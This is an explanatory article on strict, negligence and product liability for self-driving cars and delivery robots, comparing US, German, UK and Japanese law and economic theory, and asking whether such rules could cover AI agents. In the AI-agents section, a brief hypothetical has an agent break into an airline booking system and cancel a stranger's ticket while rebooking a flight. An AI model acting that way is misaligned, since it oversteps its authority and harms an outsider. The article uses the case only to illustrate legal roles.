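# Strict and other civil liability for autonomous vehicles, and whether it could extend to AI agents

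## What does it mean to be liable without fault?

Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Strict liability is civil liability that applies even when the person who has to pay took reasonable care. Several countries have adapted their liability rules to self-driving cars, often so that an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The party that pays may be the person who keeps the car, an insurer, the manufacturer, an operating company or a user. Lawmakers and legal scholars now debate whether similar rules could cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision.

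A defendant who loses a civil case pays the injured person, whereas a convicted defendant pays a fine to the state or goes to prison. Smith and Neznamov (2019) write in *It's Not the Robot's Fault!*, a comparison of Russian and American law, that civil liability is meant to encourage reasonable behaviour, compensate victims and channel the wish for retribution. The same accident can lead to both kinds of case, and legislators sometimes write separate rules for them. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Interface's policy brief on AI agents, gives the example of the United Kingdom, where the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers civil liability for self-driving cars and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the criminal side. Most of the civil rules that matter for accidents belong to tort law, which lets an injured person claim from somebody they have no contract with.

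### Intent, negligence and strict liability

A person can owe compensation in tort because they meant to cause harm, were careless, or fall under a rule of strict liability. A lawsuit in Arizona illustrates the difference. On 22 September 2023 Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University when a six-wheeled food delivery robot crossed in front of her. According to her complaint, as summarised in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), the robot suddenly reversed as she walked behind it, hit her lower leg and knocked her to the ground. Perez is suing Starship Technologies, the company behind the robot, and an unnamed remote operator, but her allegations are unproven.

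To win a claim based on intent, Perez would have to prove that someone meant to run the robot into her and that the collision injured her, but she makes no such claim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Perez must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and thereby contributed to an injury of a kind the law compensates. American courts also exclude harm too remote from the careless act, and they give great weight to whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Perez alleges that the remote operator either failed to step in while she was walking nearby or steered the robot backward into her path. Two Arizona rules help define reasonable care here. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* allows only a business to run such a robot and requires it to have a human agent who can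 monitor or control the robot. A provision reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Operation requirements* (2026) also requires the robot to yield to pedestrians. Smith and Neznamov note that in some American states, breaking such a law counts as unreasonable conduct whatever the excuse.

Nothing on that list concerns what the operator intended. An operator who looked away for a moment can be negligent without having wished Perez any harm. A rule is strict only if the victim need not prove either intent or carelessness. People often call a rule "strict" because the victim need not prove intent, but that is also true of negligence.

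Under strict liability, Perez would have to connect her injury to something the defendant is legally responsible for, and how much more she must prove depends on the rule. Russia's civil code lists "means of transport" among the activities that pose an increased danger to others. If a court put delivery robots in that class, Perez would need to show little more than that the robot, while operating, knocked her down and hurt her. Most American states do not treat ordinary driving this way. Perez has brought a strict product liability claim, which requires her to prove a defect. Her lawyers argue that the robot's software and sensors were defective and unreasonably dangerous. They do not have to identify an engineer who made a careless mistake.

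The practical reach of strict liability is easiest to see when the conduct of the maker and the performance of the machine come apart. Smith and Neznamov work through the combinations. If a truck swerves into an automated car that could not have avoided it, and the maker was careful too, the maker owes nothing under the ordinary rules of either country. If the car swerves into a truck because it failed to recognise it in ordinary conditions that the maker should have anticipated, the maker is liable on a negligence theory and probably on a defect theory as well. A careless maker whose car nonetheless performed reasonably will usually escape, since the carelessness made no difference. That leaves the careful maker of a car that performs badly. A company might simulate billions of kilometres of driving and still miss the particular sunlight in which its car veers into a truck. A victim who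 has to prove negligence may lose that case, and a victim who can rely on strict liability may win it. (Why anyone should pay after taking every reasonable precaution is largely an economic question.)

There is also a grey area between fault and strict liability. The Principles of European Tort Law, model rules that a group of scholars published in 2005, include a provision that reverses the burden of proving fault, which Steininger (2023), in *Art 4:201 PETL*, places in that area. Starship would then have to prove that it and its operator had been careful. If it did, it would owe Perez nothing, whereas under strict liability the same proof would not help it. The terms also vary between countries. Oertel, writing on the same Principles, lists "liability for risk" (in German, *Gefährdungshaftung*), "objective liability" and "causal liability" as European names for what English-speaking lawyers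 call strict liability.

### Makers, employers and insurers

Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defect in a product. Lawyers call it strict because the claimant can win even against a careful manufacturer. A soda company that inspected its bottles properly may still have to pay when one explodes from a crack that nobody could have found. But the defect can be hard to prove. In *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Company*, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) held that a claimant must show first that the product was defective and then, separately, that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. A Toyota driver had fallen asleep, crossed the center line and hit another car, and the people injured argued that the Toyota should have had a lane departure warning. The court found no defect. Perez will have to meet the same test in Arizona. The European Union's new product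 liability directive also requires the claimant to prove defect, damage and causation, although the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes a right to request evidence from the manufacturer and some situations in which courts will presume a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

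Vicarious liability is one person's liability for a wrong done by another. The standard case is an employer who has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. If Starship's remote operator was an employee and carelessly failed to stop the robot, Starship would owe Perez compensation even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the operator well. Starship would be liable without fault, but Perez would still have to prove that the operator was negligent. The employer's responsibility also has limits. Under the Arizona statute, an agent who controls a delivery robot outside the scope of the job becomes its operator in place of the business, but a customer who only orders a delivery does not. The business is the operator under the statute only for assessing compliance with traffic laws, so who compensates a victim still depends on the general rules of liability. Whether a program can take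 the employee's place is a question of agency law.

Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold a policy that will pay the people one injures. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires a business that runs delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of general liability cover. JSH's *General Auto Insurance* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists the state's minimums for motor vehicles as $25,000 for the injury or death of one person and $50,000 for two or more in the same accident. A duty to insure does not by itself make anyone liable. Ordinarily the insurer pays because the insured owes the money, so if Starship owed Perez nothing, its insurer would owe her nothing either. Legislators can change this, and in the United Kingdom they have made the insurer of an automated vehicle directly liable to the victim.

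Recourse is the right of whoever paid the victim to recover the money from another responsible party. Smith and Neznamov give the example of a jogger who deliberately kicks a delivery robot into the path of a cyclist. In the scheme they sketch, the robot's insurer compensates the cyclist and then claims the sum back from the jogger, which lawyers call subrogation. The cyclist gets paid without first having to find the jogger, sue and collect, and the insurer bears the risk that the jogger has disappeared or has no money.

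The example comes from a sample framework, one of many possible arrangements, in which the parties around a robot become liable at different thresholds.

| What happened | Who would be liable |
|---|---|
| Someone caused harm through the robot intentionally or recklessly | That person, whatever their role |
| Someone caused harm through the robot negligently | That person, unless they were only a bystander |
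| The robot performed unreasonably, though nobody was careless | Developer, deployer and insurer |
| The robot caused harm although it performed reasonably | Insurer only |

### What the victim still has to prove

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault but must still prove the other elements of the claim. Carey (2026) reports in *Can You Believe It?* that Starship blames Perez's injuries on her own negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party. A defendant could also raise each of these arguments against a strict liability claim.

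The claimant must first prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, product or activity. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a police officer at the scene recorded a cut on Perez's arm, and doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. If Starship could show that the fracture was older than the fall, it would not have to pay for it under any of the three grounds. Causation can also involve other people's actions. On 26 October 2026 another Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a city bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot and standing passengers fell. The transport company counted up to nine injured, none of whom the robot had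 touched. A passenger who claimed against Starship would have to show that the robot's mistake made the driver brake and that the braking caused the injury. Starship might answer that the driver braked harder than necessary.

The damage must also be of a kind that the law recognises. Bodily injury and property damage almost always qualify, but pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from either, often does not. If a stalled robot blocked the exit of a garage and a driver missed a job interview, the lost salary would be pure economic loss, and in many legal systems the driver would be unlikely to recover it in tort. Some rules also limit who can claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers damage suffered by natural persons, so a company harmed by a defective product needs another legal basis for its claim.

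Many American states reduce the compensation of a claimant whose unreasonable behaviour contributed to the harm, and strict liability regimes usually allow a similar deduction. If a court found that Perez had stepped carelessly behind a moving machine, she might recover only part of her loss.

### The levels of driving automation

For cars, arguments about who was careless depend on who was supposed to be driving. Engineers describe this with a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International.

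| Level | SAE's name | Division of work while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The system either steers or controls speed; the human does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the human supervises throughout |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system drives within set conditions; the human must take over when it requests this |
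| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system drives within set conditions and needs no human to take over |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system drives wherever a human driver could |

In everyday usage, "driver assistance" covers both Level 1 and Level 2. An automated driving system operates at Levels 3 to 5, where the hardware and software perform the whole driving task. The level depends on which feature is in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. A lane departure warning like the one at issue in *Maywald* does not count as driving automation, because it only alerts the driver.

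The line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters for responsibility because it marks where the human may stop watching the road. At Level 2, a driver who looks at a phone while the car steers itself is neglecting the job, and a victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim against that driver. SAE International states that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver. At Level 3, a person looking at a phone may be doing what the design permits. The victim might then find no careless human in the car, and must either prove a case against the company that made the system or rely on a rule that requires no proof of fault. A person who ignores a request to take over may well be negligent, however. SAE's levels are engineering definitions with no legal force of their own. They describe the role that the designers intended for the human, and legislators decide the legal consequences.

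### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using websites, accounts or code, with little supervision. An ordinary chatbot produces text for a reader to act on, whereas an agent can make the purchase or change the file itself. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, emphasises autonomy, in the modest sense that neither the people who build an agent nor those who use it fully determine its behaviour in advance.

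Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to move a flight to an earlier day, and the agent, looking for a free seat, gets into the airline's booking system and cancels a stranger's ticket. The company that made the underlying AI model is the *developer*, the travel firm that runs the service on that model is the *deployer*, and the traveller who set the task is the *user*. The stranger is an *outsider*, who has no contract with any of them and may not know an agent was involved. Lawyers also use the term *principal* for the person or firm an agent acts for, whether the agent is a human or a program. Here the principal could be the traveller, the travel firm or both.

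In practice, one company may be both developer and deployer, and a firm that sets an agent to work on its own accounts is both deployer and user. The work may also be divided. Interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which separate companies may select the data, train the model, fine-tune it and write the software that connects it to outside tools, so that a victim struggles to show whose contribution caused the harm. Authors also use the term "deployer" differently. Herbosch includes drivers who choose to use an autonomous vehicle, and contrasts them with a hospital patient who is unknowingly subjected to AI. The stranger with the cancelled ticket is in the patient's position, with no say in whether anyone used the agent or how closely anyone watched it.

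## Why make someone pay who took reasonable care?

Reasonable care makes accidents less likely but seldom rules them out. When a careful person causes one anyway, a negligence rule leaves the loss with the victim, whereas strict liability moves it to the person who caused the harm. The main economic argument for strict liability is that someone who will have to pay even after being careful has a reason to consider, before any accident occurs, whether the activity is worth its risk.

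The law professor Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) was among the first economic studies of the subject, held that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, some accidents are not worth preventing, because the precautions would cost more than the harm. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) added the benefits of risky activities to the calculation. In his model, society's gain from an activity is the benefit people get from it, minus the costs of care and of accidents. The model leaves out legal costs, risk aversion and the distribution of wealth.

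### Care and activity

Suppose a trip by an automated van is worth $6 to a fleet operator. Without special care, there is a 1 in 500 chance of an accident that does $5,000 of damage to a stranger. The expected harm, which is the probability times the loss, is $10. Spending $3 on care, perhaps closer remote supervision, halves the probability and cuts the expected harm to $5. The care is reasonable because it costs $3 and prevents $5 of expected harm.

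| Operator's choice | Result for society | Operator's result under negligence | Operator's result under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip with care | 6 − 3 − 5 = −2 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Trip without care | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| No trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the careful operator owes nothing, so it makes the trip and gains $3. But a stranger bears $5 of expected harm, so society loses $2 overall. Under strict liability, the operator would have to pay for that harm and would lose $2, so it leaves the van in the depot. If the trip were worth $9, the operator would make it under either rule, and society would gain $1. The operator would also take the same care under either rule, because under strict liability spending $3 on care saves it $5 in damages, so the rules differ in how many trips they encourage.

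Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a general version. Let *x* be the spending on care per trip, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one occurs. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable operator pays that whole sum and therefore chooses *x\**. An operator under negligence also chooses *x\** if courts set the standard of care there, because spending less would make it liable for *h*. The number of trips is a separate choice. Society does best if the operator stops once a further trip would bring in less than *x\* + p(x\*)h*, which is $8 in the example. An operator under negligence continues until a further trip would bring in less than *x\**, or $3. The difference is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, so the argument for strict liability is strongest for activities that stay dangerous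 even when done carefully.

When the operator sells rides, the same effect occurs through the fare. In Shavell's 1980 example, competing taxi drivers who take due care have no liability expenses under a negligence rule, so their fares don't include the cost of injuries to pedestrians, and customers take too many rides. Under strict liability, the drivers raise fares by the expected cost of those injuries, and passengers who value the ride at less than its full cost stop taking it. All of this assumes the operator has the money to pay.

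In principle, a court could close the gap by ruling that a trip was negligent because it was not worth making, but courts rarely do this. A judge can compare a driver's speed with the speed limit, or ask whether a firm repaired its brakes. Shavell points out that deciding how many miles somebody ought to drive would require much more information, including what each trip was worth to the driver. It might also be hard to find out how far they had driven. The same problem arises with any precaution that courts cannot observe or evaluate. Shavell's examples include how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror and how much a firm spends on safety research. Automated vehicles involve many such precautions. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) doubts that courts could say whether sensors should detect black ice, or how much structural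 testing a modified material needs. A strictly liable manufacturer has a financial reason to get such decisions right whether or not a court could check them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a related case for strict liability for AI.

Common law courts nevertheless apply strict liability to only a few activities, such as using explosives and keeping wild animals. They generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, which excludes ordinary driving. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error. The reasoning in the van example applies however many other firms run vans, and a common activity can cause more total harm than a rare one.

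### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi argued that the law should put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a delivery robot keeps scraping bicycles outside a shop. The operator could prevent this with a $20 sensor, and the shop could prevent it by moving the bicycle rack for $50. The operator is the cheapest cost avoider. If it has to pay for the damage, it will buy the sensor once the expected damage exceeds $20. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court would then not have to make the comparison itself, as it does in a negligence case.

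The idea works best when either party alone could have prevented the accident. Shavell notes that Calabresi assumed this in his early work. In many road accidents both parties can reduce the risk, and the most efficient solution is for each to take some care.

For automated vehicles, the usual candidate is the manufacturer. An article published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that vehicle manufacturers are best placed to reduce accident costs and to insure against them. *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) proposes replacing Calabresi's test with a search for the "best algorithmic risk governor". Segal examines medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated credit decisions, and complains that courts concentrate on the person who used the system. Segal would instead look for whoever controls the training data, the model's design and the monitoring, and can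 observe risks across all users. A manufacturer with records from every car it has sold may notice a fault that no single owner could. But one firm may train the model while another monitors its use, and a court would still have to choose between them or divide the loss.

### Careless victims

Strict liability can also make victims less careful. If the operator always pays in full, a shop owner has less reason to move a bicycle rack out of a robot's path. In Shavell's model, fully compensated victims take no care at all. The effect is probably smaller for bodily injury, since few people would accept a broken leg in return for damages.

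The standard solution is to reduce the award if the victim was at fault or, under a contributory negligence defence, to deny it altogether. Both rules give victims a financial reason to be careful. But they also make strict liability harder to administer, because a court must then decide what reasonable care by the victim would have been, as well as establish the harm and who caused it.

The defence does not limit how often careful victims expose themselves to risk. In Shavell's example, under strict liability with the defence, drivers drive the right amount, but careful pedestrians walk too much because drivers pay for their injuries. Under negligence, careful drivers drive too much, while pedestrians, who bear their own losses, walk the right amount. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can correct both problems. To do so, it would have to make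 each side bear the whole loss, but a pedestrian who is compensated by the driver no longer bears it. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity is more important to limit. This helps explain why the law imposes strict liability for explosives. Blasting is a distinctive source of danger, while the people nearby are usually going about their ordinary lives.

### When two automated cars collide

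The problem is worse when the same people are both injurers and victims. In Shavell's 2019 model, every vehicle is fully automated and each accident involves two of them. Suppose the owners, A and B, each lose $25,000 in a collision, so the accident costs society $50,000. Without liability, each owner bears their own $25,000 loss. Under strict liability, A and B pay each other $25,000, so each is still $25,000 worse off.

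Making the manufacturers strictly liable to the other car's owner produces the same result. Each manufacturer would recover its expected damages from its customers, and Shavell assumes it would do so by charging a fee per mile. Owners would be compensated for their own losses but pay an equal amount, on average, in fees, so they would still treat a $50,000 accident as if it cost $25,000. If a $1,000 safety feature reduced the expected number of accidents by 0.025, it would save society $1,250 but the buyer only $625, so the buyer would refuse it. Owners would also travel too much. An extra 1,000 miles might cause $750 of expected harm, but the owner would count only $375 of it.

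Shavell proposes that the owner or the manufacturer pay damages to the state. A would then bear their own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000, directly or through the mileage fee, for B's loss. B would be in the same position. Each would face the full $50,000 when choosing a car or deciding whether to travel, and would buy the safety feature. Together they would bear $100,000 for a $50,000 accident, but this would not make them too cautious, because strangers choose their cars and journeys separately. In this model, a negligence rule for manufacturers could achieve the right level of vehicle safety, but people would still travel too much.

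The most obvious objection is that the victims receive nothing. Shavell replies that they can insure themselves against injury and damage, and that such insurance compensates people more cheaply than lawsuits do. But the proposal still gives up compensation, the defining function of civil liability, and Shavell admits to stretching the word "liability". The payment resembles a tax on accidents. It also gives both owners a reason to hide a collision, which would save them a combined $50,000. Shavell expects the vehicles' electronic records to prevent this. Because the rule relies on those records, he hesitates to recommend it for other kinds of accident.

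The finding that ordinary strict liability changes nothing also assumes that buyers know how safe each car is. If they do, a manufacturer that neglects safety loses customers even without liability. Shavell's 1980 article shows that restaurants take too little care without liability if diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, because diners then cannot reward a restaurant for being unusually clean. If car buyers likewise cannot tell which driving software is safer, making manufacturers strictly liable would improve safety. Shavell thinks that independent testing could give buyers this information.

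The symmetry also disappears when a car hits a pedestrian, who suffers most of the harm and does little damage to the car. Shavell's rule could in principle cover pedestrians and cyclists, but an injured cyclist would then receive no damages and would owe the state for any damage to the car. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well for accidents in which one side suffers nearly all the harm. The proposal is mainly a reason to doubt that strict liability improves behaviour in collisions between similar cars, and a much weaker reason to doubt it when a car injures someone outside it.

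### Different rules for people and machines

Ryan Abbott (2018) raises a different objection in *The Reasonable Computer*. American law usually judges human drivers by negligence but holds the suppliers of defective machines strictly liable. This difference may keep people driving even when a machine would be safer.

Suppose a machine costs $4 per trip and causes $2 of expected harm, while a careful human driver costs $3 and causes $5. The total cost to society is $6 for the machine and $8 for the human. If the machine's supplier is strictly liable and passes the cost on, a business pays $6 for the machine but only $3 for the human, who owes nothing after taking reasonable care. The business therefore chooses the human, even though the machine costs society less.

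Abbott argues that putting more machines on the road can save more lives than making them safer. In his example, a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second computer of the original kind reduces it to 20.

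Abbott's remedy is to judge the machine by negligence too. The manufacturer would first have to prove that its system was safer on average than a person. A court would then ask whether the machine had acted as a reasonable person would have, without examining its design. If the machine had not, the manufacturer would pay. If evidence later showed that the system was more dangerous than people, strict liability would return. Abbott would keep strict liability for ordinary defects, such as a flaw that makes a crane tip over. But if a computer operating the crane dropped a steel frame in the wrong place, he would apply the test that a human operator would face.

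In the example above, this change is not enough. If neither driver is negligent, the machine costs the business $4 and the human still costs $3. The change would work if the machine cost $2 per trip to run, because its total cost would be $4 under strict liability, more than the human, but only $2 under negligence. Abbott's longer-term proposal would make a bigger difference. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, he would hold human drivers to the standard of a "reasonable computer". Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable even if no human could have stopped in time. People could still choose to drive, but they would be close to strictly liable for the consequences.

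Strict liability for both would also remove the distortion, because the business would then compare $6 with $8 and choose the machine. The Cato Institute article supports a version of this in which manufacturers bear the accident costs of the cars they sell. Safer automated cars would then become cheaper to buy than conventional ones, and victims would keep all their protection. Abbott acknowledges that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to improve their products, but thinks most consumers would rather avoid an accident than have a better chance of compensation.

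Abbott may also overstate how differently the law now treats people and machines. Victims must still prove a defect, so they would bear some of the machine's $2 of harm themselves. Some might even prefer Abbott's negligence test, since it can be easier to show that a car drove badly than to find out what was wrong with its software. His objection applies fully to a rule under which the machine's supplier pays for every accident while careful human drivers pay for none.

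### Who profits from the risk?

Many people support strict liability because they think it is fairer. In the van example, the careful operator gains $3 under negligence while a stranger bears $5 of expected harm and gets nothing in return. On this view, whoever profits from a risk should bear its losses. The argument does not depend on whether strict liability changes anyone's behaviour. It would still apply if the van's trip were worth $9 and the operator were right to make it.

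Negligence law does not limit liability to people who deserve blame, which weakens the objection that a careful operator has done nothing wrong and so should not have to pay. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837 that Abbott discusses, the defence argued that a man of below-average intelligence should not have to meet the standard of an ordinary person. The court disagreed. Someone who cannot meet that standard has to pay despite doing their best, and strict liability extends this burden to more people.

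It is also hard to say who profits, since passengers benefit from a fleet operator's trips too, and a pedestrian hit by a delivery van may order deliveries herself. But if the operator raises fares to cover its liability costs, at least the people who use the service pay for its accidents. Thousands of customers also share a loss that could ruin one person. The California judge Roger Traynor made a similar argument in 1944, in a case against a Coca-Cola bottler, when he wrote that the manufacturer was best placed to protect the public against the risk of injury. Victims could spread the loss through their own insurance instead, but then they would pay premiums for a risk that somebody else created.

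Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, compares the risks that the parties impose on each other. Two motorists on the same road expose each other to roughly equal danger, so neither has an obvious complaint if the other drives carefully and an accident still happens. A van endangers a pedestrian far more than the pedestrian endangers the van, so the pedestrian has a stronger claim to compensation without proof of fault. Because the comparison does not depend on profit, it also covers a private owner who earns nothing from an automated car but puts pedestrians at greater risk than they impose in return.

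## Who pays first when a self-driving car injures someone?

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist who had the right of way. The taxi is a Level 4 car whose keeper is a fleet company, and the automated driving system was in control throughout. The cyclist needs several operations and never fully recovers. Her loss is €500,000, almost all of it for treatment, care and lost earnings, with €2,000 for the bicycle. To avoid converting currencies, assume the same crash would cost her £430,000 in the United Kingdom, 90 million yen in Japan and 4 million yuan in China.

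In all four countries, a motor insurer would normally pay first, and the cyclist would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The manufacturer would pay later, if at all. Compulsory insurance would cover her whole loss in Germany and the United Kingdom, but less than half of it in Japan and a twentieth of it in China.

### Germany

Germany applies the same rule to self-driving cars as to ordinary ones. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, or StVG) makes the keeper strictly liable for injury and property damage arising from the operation of the vehicle. The cyclist must prove that the taxi injured her while in operation, and how much she lost. She doesn't have to prove whether a sensor, the software or a mechanic was to blame. The rule used to exempt all vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, but in 2021 legislators withdrew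 that exemption for vehicles while they are driving themselves, so the rule now also protects people hit by slow self-driving shuttle buses.

The keeper's main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. The German parliament's research service explains in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that a technical defect or an error by the automation does not normally qualify, because it is part of the risk of running the car. The keeper can also argue that the cyclist was careless. If she had been riding in the dark without lights and a court put a quarter of the blame on her, she would receive €375,000. A nine-year-old would generally receive the full amount, because German law does not hold children under ten responsible for carelessness in accidents with motor vehicles.

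Section 12 caps the keeper's strict liability for injuries at €5 million per accident, however many people are hurt, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. The cyclist's claim is about a twentieth of that. Claims could exceed the cap if a driverless lorry hit a full coach, but the cap limits only strict liability. Anyone whose negligence contributed to the crash is liable without limit under the civil code.

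In practice the cyclist would claim directly from the keeper's insurer, as German law allows. The insurer cannot make her wait for engineers to work out what went wrong with the software.

For an ordinary car, section 18 adds a claim against the driver, whom the law presumes to be at fault unless they prove otherwise. A Level 4 taxi has no driver, so the 2021 legislation introduced a *technical supervisor*, a person outside the car who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Suppose the taxi stops at roadworks and proposes going round them through the cycle lane, the supervisor agrees without looking at the camera image, and the taxi injures a cyclist. The supervisor has probably been negligent, but the presumption of fault does not extend to supervisors, so the cyclist would have to prove the negligence herself. The software might also be to blame, because the Act requires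 the car to check the manoeuvre and to stop in a safe place if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

The injured person has little reason to pursue the supervisor, since the keeper is liable anyway and must also insure the supervisor. A negligence claim against the supervisor, or a claim that the keeper neglected its own duties, is useful mainly when losses exceed the ceiling. For a Level 4 car, the keeper's duties include regular maintenance and a daily check before departure.

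After paying €500,000, the insurer can try to recover it from the manufacturer. According to the research service, these claims are often slow and unsuccessful, because the insurer has to prove a specific breach of duty with limited access to the system's data. When a claim fails, the insurer bears the cost and spreads it over its customers' premiums. The service still expects manufacturers to carry a growing share, and it says the biggest open liability question is how insurers and manufacturers will divide the costs.

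These statements rest on little experience with Level 4 cars. The same paper reports that no vehicles in Germany had a Level 4 operating licence in April 2026, although tests were under way in many cities. The rules were also written with companies in mind. A 2021 Bundestag bill assumed that private citizens would not keep such vehicles for the foreseeable future. A fleet company can absorb higher premiums or negotiate with the manufacturer over who pays them, which a private owner could hardly do.

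### United Kingdom

A cyclist hit by a human driver in Britain ordinarily has to prove negligence, which might be impossible if nobody was driving. Parliament therefore made the insurer liable under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer must pay if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain and someone suffers damage as a result.

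The cyclist has to show that the taxi was legally an automated vehicle, that it was driving itself and that it caused her injuries. Under section 1 of the 2018 Act, a vehicle counts as automated if it is on a list kept by the transport secretary. The secretary must list the vehicles that can, in the secretary's opinion, safely drive themselves in at least some situations, and that may lawfully do so. The liability rules have applied since April 2021, but the list the government published a year later was empty, so this example assumes that the taxi has been added.

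The insurer would pay the full £430,000. There is no limit on compensation for injury, and the £1.2 million limit for property damage is far above the price of a bicycle. Under section 3, a court can reduce the award if the cyclist's carelessness contributed to the accident. Judges normally do this by comparing the fault of two people, but here they must treat the taxi's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault and compare that with the cyclist's fault.

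It is less clear whether the insurer must pay if the taxi drove perfectly and the cyclist swerved into it. The insurer is liable for accidents "caused by" the vehicle, and the Act adds only that this includes accidents the vehicle partly caused. A judge might decide that the cyclist alone caused the crash. The Act does not require proof of fault, but a court could end up considering something very like fault to decide what caused the accident.

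Under section 4, a policy may exclude or limit payment to an insured person if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibits and that this person made or knew about. The same applies if an insured person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The Act allows no other exclusions, and these two do not affect the insurer's duty to pay the cyclist. If the fleet company had put off a safety-critical update to the braking software, the insurer would still have to pay her, but it could then recover the money from the company as far as the policy allowed.

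Under section 5, anyone else who is liable to the cyclist for the accident becomes liable to the insurer. A summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, points out that this right rests on existing common law and product liability rules. The insurer therefore has to prove the negligence or defect that the cyclist did not have to prove. If it recovers more than it paid out, it must pay her the surplus.

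The statute makes the owner liable only if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some publicly owned vehicles are. The firm also describes this rule too broadly, writing that the owner is liable if the vehicle is uninsured. If the fleet company had failed to buy a policy, the cyclist would have to claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, or sue for negligence or product liability.

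The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible for how the car drives, but not who compensates the cyclist. Every authorised vehicle will need an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for its driving. The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take control. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be convicted of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or going through a red light, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A taxi with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. Authorisation will also replace the 2018 Act's list.

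The 2018 Act makes the insurer liable but leaves everyone else's liability as it was. The user therefore has no immunity from a civil claim, and the cyclist could still sue them if the user's carelessness contributed to the crash. The manufacturer owes nothing to the cyclist or the insurer unless one of them can establish a claim under the ordinary rules. Interface describes the 2018 and 2024 Acts together as moving liability from the user to the manufacturer or developer, which is too simple as an account of compensation. Even on the regulatory side, the 2024 Act relies mainly on fines and on the power to suspend or withdraw authorisation, and it reserves criminal offences for conduct such as giving the regulator false safety information.

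The 2024 Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, the user-in-charge has no immunity yet, but the insurer's duty to pay has been law for more than five years.

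### Japan

In Japan, Article 3 of the Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes a person who puts a vehicle into operation for their own benefit liable if its operation kills or injures someone else. Lawyers call this person the *operator*, who is usually the owner. The test is who controls the vehicle's use and benefits from it. The taxi's operator would be the fleet company, wherever its staff were at the time.

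The cyclist has to prove that the operation of the taxi injured her. To avoid paying, the company must prove all of the following:

- neither it nor any driver failed to take care in operating the vehicle;
- the victim, or a third party other than the driver, was at fault;
- the vehicle had no structural defect or malfunction.

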